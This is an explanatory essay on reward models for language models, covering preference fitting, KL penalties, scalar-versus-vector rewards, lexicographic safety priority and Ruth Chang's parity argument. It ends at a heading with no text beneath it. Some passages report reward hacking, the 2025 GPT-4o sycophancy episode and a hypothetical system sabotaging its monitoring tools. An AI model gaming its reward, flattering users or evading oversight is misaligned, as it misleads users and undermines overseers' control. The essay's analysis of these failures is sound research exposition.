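# Reward models that distinguish kinds of good outcome

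## What a reward model learns and what a single score leaves out

A reward model is a machine-learning model that learns from human or AI judgements to score outcomes. Developers then train a second model, called the policy, to produce outcomes that score well. In work on language models, the outcome is usually an answer to a prompt, and the policy is the chatbot or agent that people eventually use. Developers use reward models when nobody can write down a rule for what counts as good, for example when judging whether a letter of condolence is kind.

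A typical reward model gives each answer a single number, called a scalar reward. People may think an answer is good for many reasons, and the number does not record which ones applied. Researchers have tried several ways of adding these distinctions to the reward, and each must eventually turn them into a signal that can train a policy.

### From comparisons to scores

Training usually starts with a rater comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper in this line, used pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour. A rater could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say she couldn't compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as an even split and left out the pairs that raters couldn't compare.

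Training often discards the strength of a preference too. When raters grade answers on a scale, the most common practice is to keep only which answer won, according to *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on learning from human feedback. Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength of the preference in training, but the Llama 3 team stopped doing so after seeing diminishing gains.

The Bradley-Terry model then turns comparisons into scores. It makes the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

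$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle: the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Only gaps matter, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the comparisons.

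Suppose raters prefer A to B in 8 comparisons out of 10. If A and B have equal scores, the average loss is 0.69. If A scores 3 higher, the loss is 0.65, because the two comparisons that favoured B now add a large loss. The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39, where the formula gives A exactly an 80 per cent chance of being preferred. If raters also prefer B to C in 6 comparisons out of 10, the best gap between B and C is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Setting C at 0 puts B at 0.41 and A at 1.79, which predicts that raters would prefer A to C 86 per cent of the time, although nobody has compared them.

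A real reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state, typically thousands of numbers, into one score. Because it computes scores rather than looking them up in a table, it can score answers no rater has seen. But the extra layer also reduces everything the network has represented about an answer to that single score.

### From scores to a trained policy

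In the next stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons, so some strange texts will score far better than they deserve, and a policy under enough pressure will find them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

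$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows when the trained policy puts probability on answers that the reference policy would rarely give. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied the penalty at every token to discourage such answers.

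Lambert writes in *Regularization* that this is still the most popular restraint in training on human feedback as of 2026. It is becoming less common in other training. In *Lecture 10*, he notes that the recent recipes for GLM-5 and the Kimi models leave it out, partly, he says, because rewards a program can verify are much harder to over-optimise than learned ones.

The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results are rescaled to sum to one. For any two answers this gives

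$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \cdot e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

In Bradley-Terry terms, a score gap of 0.1 is a 52.5 per cent preference for the higher-scoring answer, which is close to a coin toss. Yet with $\beta = 0.05$, the same gap at the optimum makes that answer about 7.4 times as common relative to the other as it was before. If the two answers have equal scores, their ratio does not change.

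### Two answers, one score

A woman writes to a chatbot that her father has had a crushing pressure in his chest for half an hour. One possible answer is correct but curt, saying in two sentences that this may be a heart attack and that she should call an ambulance now. Another clearly explains the possible causes, from acid reflux to angina, in several paragraphs but never tells her to call anyone. The reward model gives both answers 0.7. If the reference policy wrote the long answer three times as often as the short one, then by the formula above the trained policy will too.

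Three different things can have gone wrong here, and they call for different repairs.

One is a loss of structure, because preferences may form a pattern that no single score can represent. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C, but people's judgements need not follow that rule. The raters in the earlier example preferred A to B in 8 cases out of 10 and B to C in 6. If they then compared A with C directly, they might prefer C in 7 out of 10. With ten comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit would give A and C the same score and put B 0.41 lower. It would predict that A is preferred to B 60 per cent of the time, when the actual figure was 80, and that C is usually preferred to B, when the raters usually preferred B. More comparisons with the same frequencies would not improve the fit, since these are already the best scores available.

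A single score also hides incomparability, and this loss is harder to notice. A reward model can fit a gap of zero between two answers because raters find them equally good, because raters are evenly divided, or because raters had to choose and saw no common measure. The classical justification for using one number is von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem, which derives a numerical utility from assumptions about how a rational chooser's preferences relate to one another. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that researchers in several fields dispute those assumptions for the people who supply feedback, whose preferences change over time and with how a choice is displayed.

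A single score can also lose the reasons behind preferences, even when those preferences form a consistent order. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, describe the ideal scalar as a weighted sum, $r \approx \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ lists an answer's qualities and $\mathbf{w}$ how much each matters for this prompt. Suppose the short answer earns 1.0 for urgent advice and 0.4 for thoroughness, and the long answer earns the reverse. With weights of 0.5 each, both total 0.7. The total reflects both qualities, but nobody can recover their separate scores from it.

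The problem starts in the data, because a comparison records which answer won but not why. Wang and colleagues argue that the reward model infers the reasons from patterns across the whole dataset, so if winning answers tend to be detailed or polite, it gives detail and politeness more weight everywhere, even where they are irrelevant. Their argument is theoretical but plausible.

Having the reward model write out its reasons may not solve the problem. Some reward models already critique both answers before giving a verdict. Wang and colleagues compared such critiques with ones that people had written for the same pairs, and found that 20 to 30 per cent of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. For one specialised model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 44 per cent, though I would not rely on any of these exact percentages. With only two possible verdicts, a model can easily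 be right for the wrong reason. The researchers saw very little of this on mathematics problems, where guessing rarely works.

A critique counted as flawed if it differed from the human critique, so a sound reason the human had not mentioned could count against the model.

Finally, the distinction can be lost in aggregation, the rule that combines several scores into the single signal reinforcement learning needs for each answer. Suppose the designer keeps the two scores apart, as a vector reward with one number per attribute. Averaging them again gives both answers 0.7, and taking the lower score gives both 0.4. Any rule that treats the two attributes alike must produce a tie, because each answer has the same pair of numbers in opposite order, so the distinction recorded in the vector is lost just before training.

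### What a designer may want to keep apart

Designers have four kinds of distinction to choose from, and the chest-pain question can illustrate most of them.

Attributes are qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and tone. Scoring each one separately preserves the reasons for a rating, which a single score loses, but somebody must choose the list of attributes in advance. Wang and colleagues think this works for tasks with clear rules, such as writing database queries or checking facts, but breaks down in open-ended conversation, where the qualities that matter change from one prompt to the next.

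Priority classes rank the qualities of an answer by importance. With a weighted sum, an answer that fails to advise calling an ambulance can make up for it by being thorough enough. Under strict (lexicographic) priority, thoroughness counts only between answers that tie on urgent advice, so it can never make up for that omission.

A designer may also want to mark two options as on a par. The philosopher Ruth Chang uses this term for options that can be compared even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Two condolence letters, one plain and one warm, might be on a par. Or a designer may prefer written criteria, each a single requirement that an answer meets or fails, such as "tells the reader to call an ambulance". A weighted list of these criteria is called a rubric, and a language model acting as judge decides which ones an answer meets.

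The four can overlap. For example, a rubric can contain priority classes, and a criterion can represent an attribute. None of them determines the aggregation method on its own.

### How a reward departs from its original objective

The original objective is what the reward was first meant to track, as defined by the initial instruction, preference data or rubric. For the medical chatbot, it might be the kind of help a careful doctor would give, as the raters' guidelines describe and their comparisons illustrate. Training can move the model away from that objective while the reward stays fixed, or the reward itself can change.

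Training a policy on a fixed reward can lead to reward hacking, where the policy raises the measured reward while moving away from the original objective. Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, whereas a policy that hacks its reward also scores well on new prompts, and the fault is in what the score measures. Such a policy typically produces long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than short ones.

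The standard early measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised answers against the smaller models. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

That left open how far is too far for a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a stand-in of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

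$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the policy may spend. Past the point where $K$ reaches about $\log M$, further movement buys nothing and risks over-optimisation. Data is a slow remedy: on this formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a quarter. The fit is very good, with $R^2$ between 97 and 99 per cent. But both studies define true quality as the output of a scalar reward model. They measure how far a policy strays from one number, and they cannot detect anything that this number already leaves out.

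The other danger is drift, where refining the reward or training its judge further changes which answers score highest. Each refinement can look sensible and the combined result can still go wrong, because adding a signal to the total reduces the influence of the others. Suppose the existing reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a new signal from user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The ratings are useful evidence, but once they make up more than a third of the total, the flattering answer scores higher, even though nobody decided that it should. The KL penalty offers no particular protection, because it measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, not whether the reward has changed.

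In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and the post reports no training run with the new signal removed, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. Before release, offline evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation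 for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the evaluation and trial results.

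## Whether one number is enough: the dispute over scalar reward

Every reward described so far ends up as one number per answer. Reinforcement learning researchers disagree more broadly about whether a reward has to be a single number. In 2021 four researchers at DeepMind claimed that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence, and twelve others replied that it isn't.

### The case for a single reward

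Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Their main example is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To eat well in a real forest, it has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. Perception, memory and social skill don't need to be set as separate goals, because a squirrel without them goes hungry.

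Silver and colleagues' evidence from machines is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward given only at the end of the game, +1 for winning and −1 for losing. It learned openings, tactics and endgames together, whereas earlier researchers had worked on them separately and struggled to combine them. Silver and colleagues conjecture that richer environments would produce broader abilities in the same way, though they don't guarantee how much experience this would take. Course slides from McGill University call the paper a thought experiment, which seems fair.

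"Reward Is Enough" treats learning with several objectives as a special case. It argues that a scalar can already represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. It also argues that a system with sparse reward still has enough information, since it can learn to predict future reward from what it observes and then learn from those predictions.

A footnote in *Reward is enough* distinguishes the paper's claim from the reward hypothesis, which co-author Richard Sutton had proposed in 2004. According to that hypothesis, anything we mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. The paper's claim is about which abilities emerge when a system pursues a reward, while the hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express. The hypothesis matters more to anyone building a reward model, because a system can become very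 capable by pursuing the wrong reward.

### The case for a vector

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that a scalar reward suffices for some abilities, such as imitation. But they argue that most real decisions involve conflicting objectives, and that a fixed weighted sum restricts which compromises a system can find, because some good compromises are not the best option under any weights. Some orderings, such as strict priority among objectives, cannot be represented by a single number.

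They also argue that goals change. When the make-up of the total reward changes, a system that receives the components can learn about all of them and switch almost at once, but one that has only ever received the total has no basis for adapting. *LEMUR* (2026) applies this idea to learned rewards by training a separate reward model for each stream of preference feedback, together with a set of policies that make different trade-offs. It was designed for continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, rather than for language.

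Vamplew and colleagues' argument from biology is weaker. Animals have many drives, and the value of food relative to water depends on whether the animal is hungry or thirsty, so they conclude that no single objective can describe an animal. But Hamidi and Deacon, who also criticize scalar reward, concede in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) that a fixed function can combine many drives into one number. The function can stay fixed even when the weights shift with context, because hunger can be part of the state that the reward depends on. In their view, a scalar does not fit a drive that works as a limit, such as the need to keep the risk of death below a set level, because the animal is not adding that risk to a total.

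Vamplew and colleagues' most persuasive argument is about oversight. Silver and colleagues imagine a system that earns a point for every round pebble it collects and ends up inventing technology and founding a pebble-collecting corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. They would rather give a system several explicit objectives that people can inspect and adjust. If a self-driving car with a scalar reward hurts someone, the only available explanation is that its action had the highest expected reward. With separate scores for travel time, energy use and harm, investigators could see which trade-offs it had made.

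A system with separate scores can still pursue them without limit, and one that maximises both pebbles and shells in this way is no safer than one that maximises only pebbles. Vamplew and colleagues also admit that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers. Still, their practical case doesn't depend on the mathematics, since nobody may be able to construct a suitable scalar even if one exists.

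### When preferences fit into one number

Each side claims that its view is the more general one. Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective learning as a special case of maximising a scalar reward, while Vamplew and colleagues treat a scalar as a vector with one entry. But a system with a vector reward still has to choose between options, and if its choices are coherent enough, giving each option a single score can reproduce all of them.

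What counts as coherent enough is the subject of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, adapt to reinforcement learning. The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with given probabilities. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. This excludes options that are on a par in Chang's sense.
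- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. The raters in the earlier example, who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, broke this axiom.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
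- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility $u$, one number per outcome, such that

$$A \succeq B \iff \mathbb{E}_A[u] \geq \mathbb{E}_B[u]$$

The best reply to the demand for vectors comes from Bowling and colleagues, who give the example of a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If the designer's choices between lotteries obey the axioms, one number per journey reproduces those choices, however complicated the trade-offs. The designer may need the separate qualities to work out that number, but the taxi can maximise it without them.

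Reinforcement learning usually pays out reward step by step. With the four axioms alone, the reward for a step can simply be the change in utility that it brings, $r = u(\text{history after}) - u(\text{history before})$. That reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The standard methods use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and for this Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. It requires that putting the same event $t$ in front of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. With all five axioms, utility takes the familiar form of a discounted sum, where $h$ is the future that follows $t$:

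$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Simple goals can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot visits two doors in turn and should leave exactly one of them open, and the reward at each door depends only on what the robot does there. The two acceptable results (open-shut and shut-open) then have the same combined reward as the two unacceptable ones (open-open and shut-shut), because each pair of results includes every door's reward for "open" and for "shut" once. So the acceptable results cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express for this kind of reason, and gave efficient algorithms for identifying them. Two of those colleagues, Singh and Precup, also co-wrote *Reward is enough*. A scalar reward can still work for the door task if the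 robot remembers what it did at the first door, because the reward can then depend on both doors.

An ordinary reward model doesn't learn von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility, however, because raters compare answers, not lotteries over answers. Suppose they prefer a good answer to a misspelt version in 95 comparisons out of 100, and just as often prefer it to a version that recommends a lethal dose. The Bradley-Terry model scores both bad versions 2.94 below the good one. If asked about lotteries, the same raters would surely accept many spelling mistakes to avoid a small chance of the lethal dose. A policy trained to maximise the expected score will treat the two errors as equally bad, even though the raters' preferences may have been coherent.

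### Three chatbots and a coin toss

Suppose three chatbots answer the woman whose father has chest pain, and each answer gets one score out of 10 for urgent advice and another for thoroughness. The Urgent chatbot scores (10, 0), the Thorough one (0, 10) and the Balanced one (4, 4).

A linear scalarisation is a weighted sum of the scores. With weight $w$ on urgent advice and $1-w$ on thoroughness, Urgent gets $10w$, Thorough gets $10(1-w)$ and Balanced gets 4. Whatever $w$ is, either Urgent or Thorough gets at least 5, so no weights rank Balanced first. A non-linear scalarisation that takes the lower of the two scores does rank Balanced first, because it gives Balanced 4 and the other two 0.

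Vamplew and colleagues are right that weighted sums miss this kind of compromise. But the example only counts against adding the scores up. A designer can take the minimum instead, which gives 0, 0 and 4, and still train on one number per answer.

Now add a chatbot that tosses a coin for each user and answers either as Urgent or as Thorough. There are two ways to apply the minimum to it:

$$\min\left(\mathbb{E}[r_1],\, \mathbb{E}[r_2]\right) = \min(5, 5) = 5, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min(r_1, r_2)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = 0$$

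The coin-tossing chatbot beats Balanced by 5 to 4 on the minimum of the averages. It loses by 0 to 4 on the average of the minimums, because every user gets an answer that fails completely on one count. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, explain that averaging first suits cases where only the balance over many runs matters, as with a bus that serves two villages on alternate days. Taking the minimum first suits cases where every run has to be acceptable. The chatbot is one of these, because the woman with the chest-pain question gains nothing from urgent advice given to somebody else.

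Only the average of the minimums amounts to a scalar on outcomes. The minimum of the averages breaks Independence. Under that rule, Urgent and Thorough are equally good, since both score 0. If each is mixed half and half with Thorough, Independence requires the two mixtures to be equally good. But Urgent mixed with Thorough is the coin toss, which scores 5, while Thorough mixed with itself is still Thorough, which scores 0. Numbers attached to single answers can't produce that result, because if Urgent's answer and Thorough's answer have the same utility, any coin toss between them has that utility too.

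The average of the minimums satisfies the four original axioms, but over several steps it can violate the fifth. In an example from Vamplew and Foale, a system first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random and then chooses which of the two to add. If it remembers what it received, it can always finish with (4, 4), for a minimum of 4, but otherwise it chooses wrongly half the time and its minimum averages 2.

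A system like this must keep track of its rewards after training ends, which may be impractical for a robot whose rewards came from laboratory sensors. A learned reward model cannot replace the actual rewards if it predicts only averages, because it would give (2, 2) for the random first step whichever result had occurred. If another route guaranteed (3, 3), a system that could not observe its rewards should take it, while one that could should aim for 4.

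Vamplew and Foale name an exception for rewards that arrive only at the end, which covers most chatbot training. A reward model that scores a finished answer receives the whole text at once, so it can take the minimum without needing memory.

### Limits, penalties and strict priority

Designers who worry about harm often want something firmer than a weighted sum, such as maximising reward subject to a limit on expected harm. Developers have trained language models this way. Suppose the limit is a 5 per cent chance of harm. A cautious plan earns 5 points with no risk, and a bold plan earns 10 points with an 8 per cent risk, so the limit rules out the bold plan. If a coin flip instead decides between carrying out the chosen plan and doing nothing, the cautious option earns 2.5 points on average, and the bold option earns 5 points with a 4 per cent risk. The bold option is now within the limit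 and earns more, so it becomes the better choice.

The preference has reversed, which breaks Independence. Bowling and colleagues show that such limits can also break Continuity, because a plan that exceeds the limit by any amount ranks below every plan that stays within it. The best policy under a limit may have to act at random, taking the risky action only some of the time so that its average stays within the limit.

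Strict, or lexicographic, priority violates only the Continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a theorem that Hausner proved in 1954. If preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, vectors of utilities can represent them, with the first entry that differs deciding which vector ranks higher. So if preferences satisfy those three axioms but no scalar can represent them, they must include a strict priority.

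Shakerinava and colleagues then add an axiom they call Safety First. It describes an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. To see why this breaks Continuity, take a very good safe outcome, an ordinary safe outcome and the disaster. A mixture of the very good outcome and the disaster is worse than the ordinary outcome if it contains any chance of disaster, and better if it contains none. It is never exactly as good. Two numbers are then enough to compare any two options. Write $s$ for an option's probability of safety and $v$ for its expected utility when all goes well. Then option A is better than option B in just two cases:

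$$s_A > s_B, \quad \text{or} \quad s_A = s_B \text{ with } v_A > v_B$$

In one planning example, an agent has four steps on a map of coloured states. Grey states give rewards, and each time the agent leaves a green, red or blue state there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster. A run that leaves one risky state is safe 90 per cent of the time and a run that leaves two is safe 81 per cent of the time, and no reward can make up for that difference. From the green state, the agent goes left because it is safer, even though it could get a high reward by going right. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right and collects more reward.

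To plan this way, the agent has to work backwards from future steps, tracking both the reward and the probability of safety. A safe step leaves that probability unchanged. A reward earned now is multiplied by the chance that the rest of the run is safe, so 10 points followed by a 90 per cent chance of safety count as 9. If preferences also don't depend on past events, and future rewards are suitably discounted, some fixed policy is best from every starting point and never needs to randomise, which isn't guaranteed for policies under a limit.

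It is tempting to imitate strict priority with a large penalty. Suppose the reward is the points gained minus 1,000 for harm, so that its expected value is

$$\text{gain} - 1000 \times P(\text{harm})$$

If harm carries a penalty of 1,000 points, a rise of 0.001 in its probability lowers the expected reward by 1 point, and any gain above 1 point outweighs it. A penalty of a million only raises that threshold to 1,000 points. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with a route past a danger zone. An agent given the penalty cuts through the edge of the zone, but it goes around if avoiding harm has strict priority or the risk limit is zero.

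A large enough penalty on risk can sometimes lead to the same choices as giving safety strict priority. If no plan can gain more than 100 points over another, and any two plans with different chances of causing harm differ by at least 0.001, then a penalty above 100,000 always favours the safer plan. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a simple scalar may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But a neural network's chance of causing harm can change by amounts far smaller than 0.001, so for a trained policy there is no smallest difference from which to set the penalty.

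Strict priority over finished outcomes is easier to express as one number when the outcomes are scored by a short checklist, although designers can still get it wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write research ideas, using a reward it calls lexicographic. Each idea is checked against nine yes-or-no criteria, five of which are primary, including feasibility. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria met. Otherwise, its reward is the number met out of all nine. An idea that meets all five primary criteria therefore scores 5, while one that meets only three primary criteria and all four secondary criteria scores 7, so the reward favours the second idea even though it fails two primary criteria.

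Five points for each primary criterion and one for each secondary criterion would have ranked finished ideas in strict order, because four secondary criteria could never outweigh a primary one. The claim by Vamplew and colleagues that a scalar cannot represent lexicographic order therefore holds for continuous quantities but not for a finite checklist. Even with the corrected points, however, primary criteria would not always take priority when outcomes are uncertain. A policy would lower its chance of meeting a primary criterion by 10 percentage points, losing half a point on average, to gain one point by securing a secondary criterion it would otherwise miss.

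True strict priority has a drawback too, because it favours a plan that is safer by one chance in a billion over a riskier plan, however large the riskier plan's benefits. Estimated risks almost never tie exactly, so the lower objective would hardly ever affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priority suits only objectives that nobody would trade off, which may be uncommon in practice.

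Some earlier algorithms treat nearly equal scores as a tie. Comparing pairs this way breaks transitivity. Suppose risks within 0.01 of each other count as tied, and three plans with risks of 0, 0.006 and 0.012 earn 0, 1 and 2 points. The 1-point plan beats the 0-point plan and the 2-point plan beats the 1-point plan, both on points, but the 0-point plan beats the 2-point plan on safety.

### Keeping the channels apart

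A designer who is happy with a weighted sum may still have reason to keep its parts separate. Steven Byrnes (2021) proposes a way to do this for powerful future systems in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, a post he labels as brainstorming. He expects such systems to choose between thoughts or plans partly by using a value function, which predicts how much reward each will lead to.

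With a scalar reward, an overseer can learn almost nothing from the value function, because a plan to sabotage the monitoring tools and a plan to reason more carefully may both have high value. The value function is also slow to reflect a change in the reward. Byrnes imagines an alien removing the pleasure you take in being admired. You would soon stop making jokes, but you might go on watching football for months before noticing that you only did it to fit in with your friends.

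He proposes feeding the system each component of the reward separately and having it learn a separate value prediction for each. The system adds up these predictions to compare plans. The policy, which determines what thoughts and actions come up, still learns from the total, so at first the system behaves exactly as it would with a scalar reward.

But overseers can now see each component of the total. They could check, for example, whether the system rates an action highly because it serves yesterday's command or last week's. If they decide that one component was a mistake, they can leave it out of the sum from the next comparison onwards. They could also change the weights, or use the lowest component score instead of the sum so that the system acts only when every component favours the action.

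Taking the minimum would need care because value predictions are averages over what might happen. The designer would be taking the minimum of those averages, which is the rule that favoured the coin-tossing chatbot. A plan with an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10) would get 5 and look balanced, even though one value is 0 in either outcome. To require that each outcome be acceptable, the designer would also have to train a prediction of the minimum itself.

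Byrnes expects his scheme to help only "on the margin". He guesses that it would need a few per cent more computing, while learning a separate policy for each component would need several times as much. He also admits that the policy would lag behind an edit, so the system would still think of old habits and might act on some without evaluating them. He thinks this is tolerable because dangerous plans would be new and clever, and a system would almost certainly consult its value function while devising them, at least if it were built like a brain. A typical chatbot, by contrast, needs no value function to write its answers once training is over, so removing a component would have no effect until developers trained it again.

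Byrnes said a very quick search had turned up no test of the idea. Readers pointed him to successor features, a 2017 method that keeps a multi-dimensional value function so that a system can adapt quickly when its rewards change. They also mentioned OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 and had extra prediction outputs, mostly for diagnosis. Another reader objected that a system that plans with a model of the world should adapt at once anyway, because it can predict that the old goals will no longer bring reward. In an August 2021 update, Byrnes wrote that he had become more confident that the scheme was practical, partly because of this literature and partly because he had come to believe that the brain does much the same thing.

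## Options that no single scale ranks: Ruth Chang's argument

The Completeness axiom allows only three verdicts on a pair of options: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. Ruth Chang, who holds the chair of jurisprudence at Oxford, thinks there is a fourth possibility, that the two are on a par. She argues that AI systems will be misaligned as long as their designers ignore it.

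### A fourth verdict

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang gives the example of choosing between becoming a physician and becoming an architect. Each career is better in some respects, and neither is at least as good as the other overall. They are very different, yet "in the same neighbourhood of value overall". Chang calls this a hard choice, using the phrase more narrowly than people usually do. Her sense excludes cases where someone knows what is best but finds it agonising to do.

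In a column for the New Statesman (2021), Chang complained that AI does not allow for such cases because it is built on the assumption that either one option is better, so you should choose it, or they are equally good, so you can flip a coin. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objected that deep learning systems weigh many complex possibilities, just as people do. They do, but Chang's complaint is about the possible results of that weighing. A reward model can weigh thousands of considerations and still produce one number per answer, and one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another.

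Chang proposes a system with a fourth output, which hands the decision to a person. She calls it "the parity model of AI", according to The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024). She told the student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026) that the change would be expensive and require rewiring the models' basic architecture, but that alignment is impossible without it.

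### No common unit, or no ranking

Incommensurability is easily confused with incomparability. Values are incommensurable if no common unit measures them, as may be true of justice and mercy. Options are incomparable if no positive relation holds between them, so that neither is better, they are not equally good, and they are not on a par.

Comparisons also need what Chang calls a covering consideration, the respect in which someone is comparing the options. Cheese is better than chalk with respect to taste. The number 2 has no taste, so the question of whether it tastes better than cheese doesn't arise.

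Options can be comparable even when the values they serve are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a forum post about one of Chang's handbook chapters, quotes her example of a state that punishes crimes in proportion to their seriousness and a meter maid who mercifully lets a driver off a parking ticket. The punishment policy is better than the meter maid's act with respect to the state's political legitimacy, and we can judge this without measuring justice and mercy in the same unit.

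*The Specification Trap* (2025) leaves out a step when it argues that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. It relies on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. But a utility function requires consistent choices between options, and people can make those without a common measure for the values behind them. The conclusion follows only if there are also options that people can't rank as better, worse or equal, and Chang needs a separate argument to show that such options exist.

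The covering consideration matters when developers collect comparisons. The forum post recommends asking raters which answer is better for humanity, instead of scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately and trading off the scores. A more specific question should make the comparisons more consistent, but two answers can still be on a par in the respect it asks about. The post excludes this possibility by assuming that one answer must be better than, worse than or equal to the other.

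### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a condolence letter to a colleague's widow. Letter A is plain and restrained, letter B is warm and expansive, and he thinks neither is better. We can test whether they are equally good by correcting one clumsy sentence in A to make A+, which he prefers to A. If A and B were equally good, he should also prefer A+ to B, because the improvement would break the tie. If he still thinks neither A+ nor B is better, A and B weren't equally good.

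Now suppose that many raters compare the letters. They split 50-50 on A against B and 50-50 on A+ against B, while 75 per cent prefer A+ to A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first result requires $r_A = r_B$. The last requires A+ to score ln 3, or about 1.10, above A. Together these give

$$P(A^+ \succ B) = \sigma(r_{A^+} - r_B) = \sigma(\ln 3) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{3}} = 0.75$$

But the raters split evenly on that pair. With the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best fit puts A at −0.343, B at 0 and A+ at 0.343. It predicts that 58 per cent of raters prefer A+ to B, 58 per cent prefer B to A, and 67 per cent prefer A+ to A. All three figures are wrong, and the first two imply preferences that the raters as a group don't have.

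Training then magnifies the error. With $\beta = 0.05$, as in the earlier example, a gap of 0.343 multiplies the ratio of A+ to B responses by about 950. Correcting a clumsy sentence would therefore make the chatbot write plain letters to almost everyone.

Letting raters say that they can't compare two answers would not be enough if developers then left those pairs out of training, as in the 2017 experiment with video clips. Only the comparison of A+ with A would remain, so the score of B would depend on what the network had learned from other letters.

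### Noise, disagreement or parity

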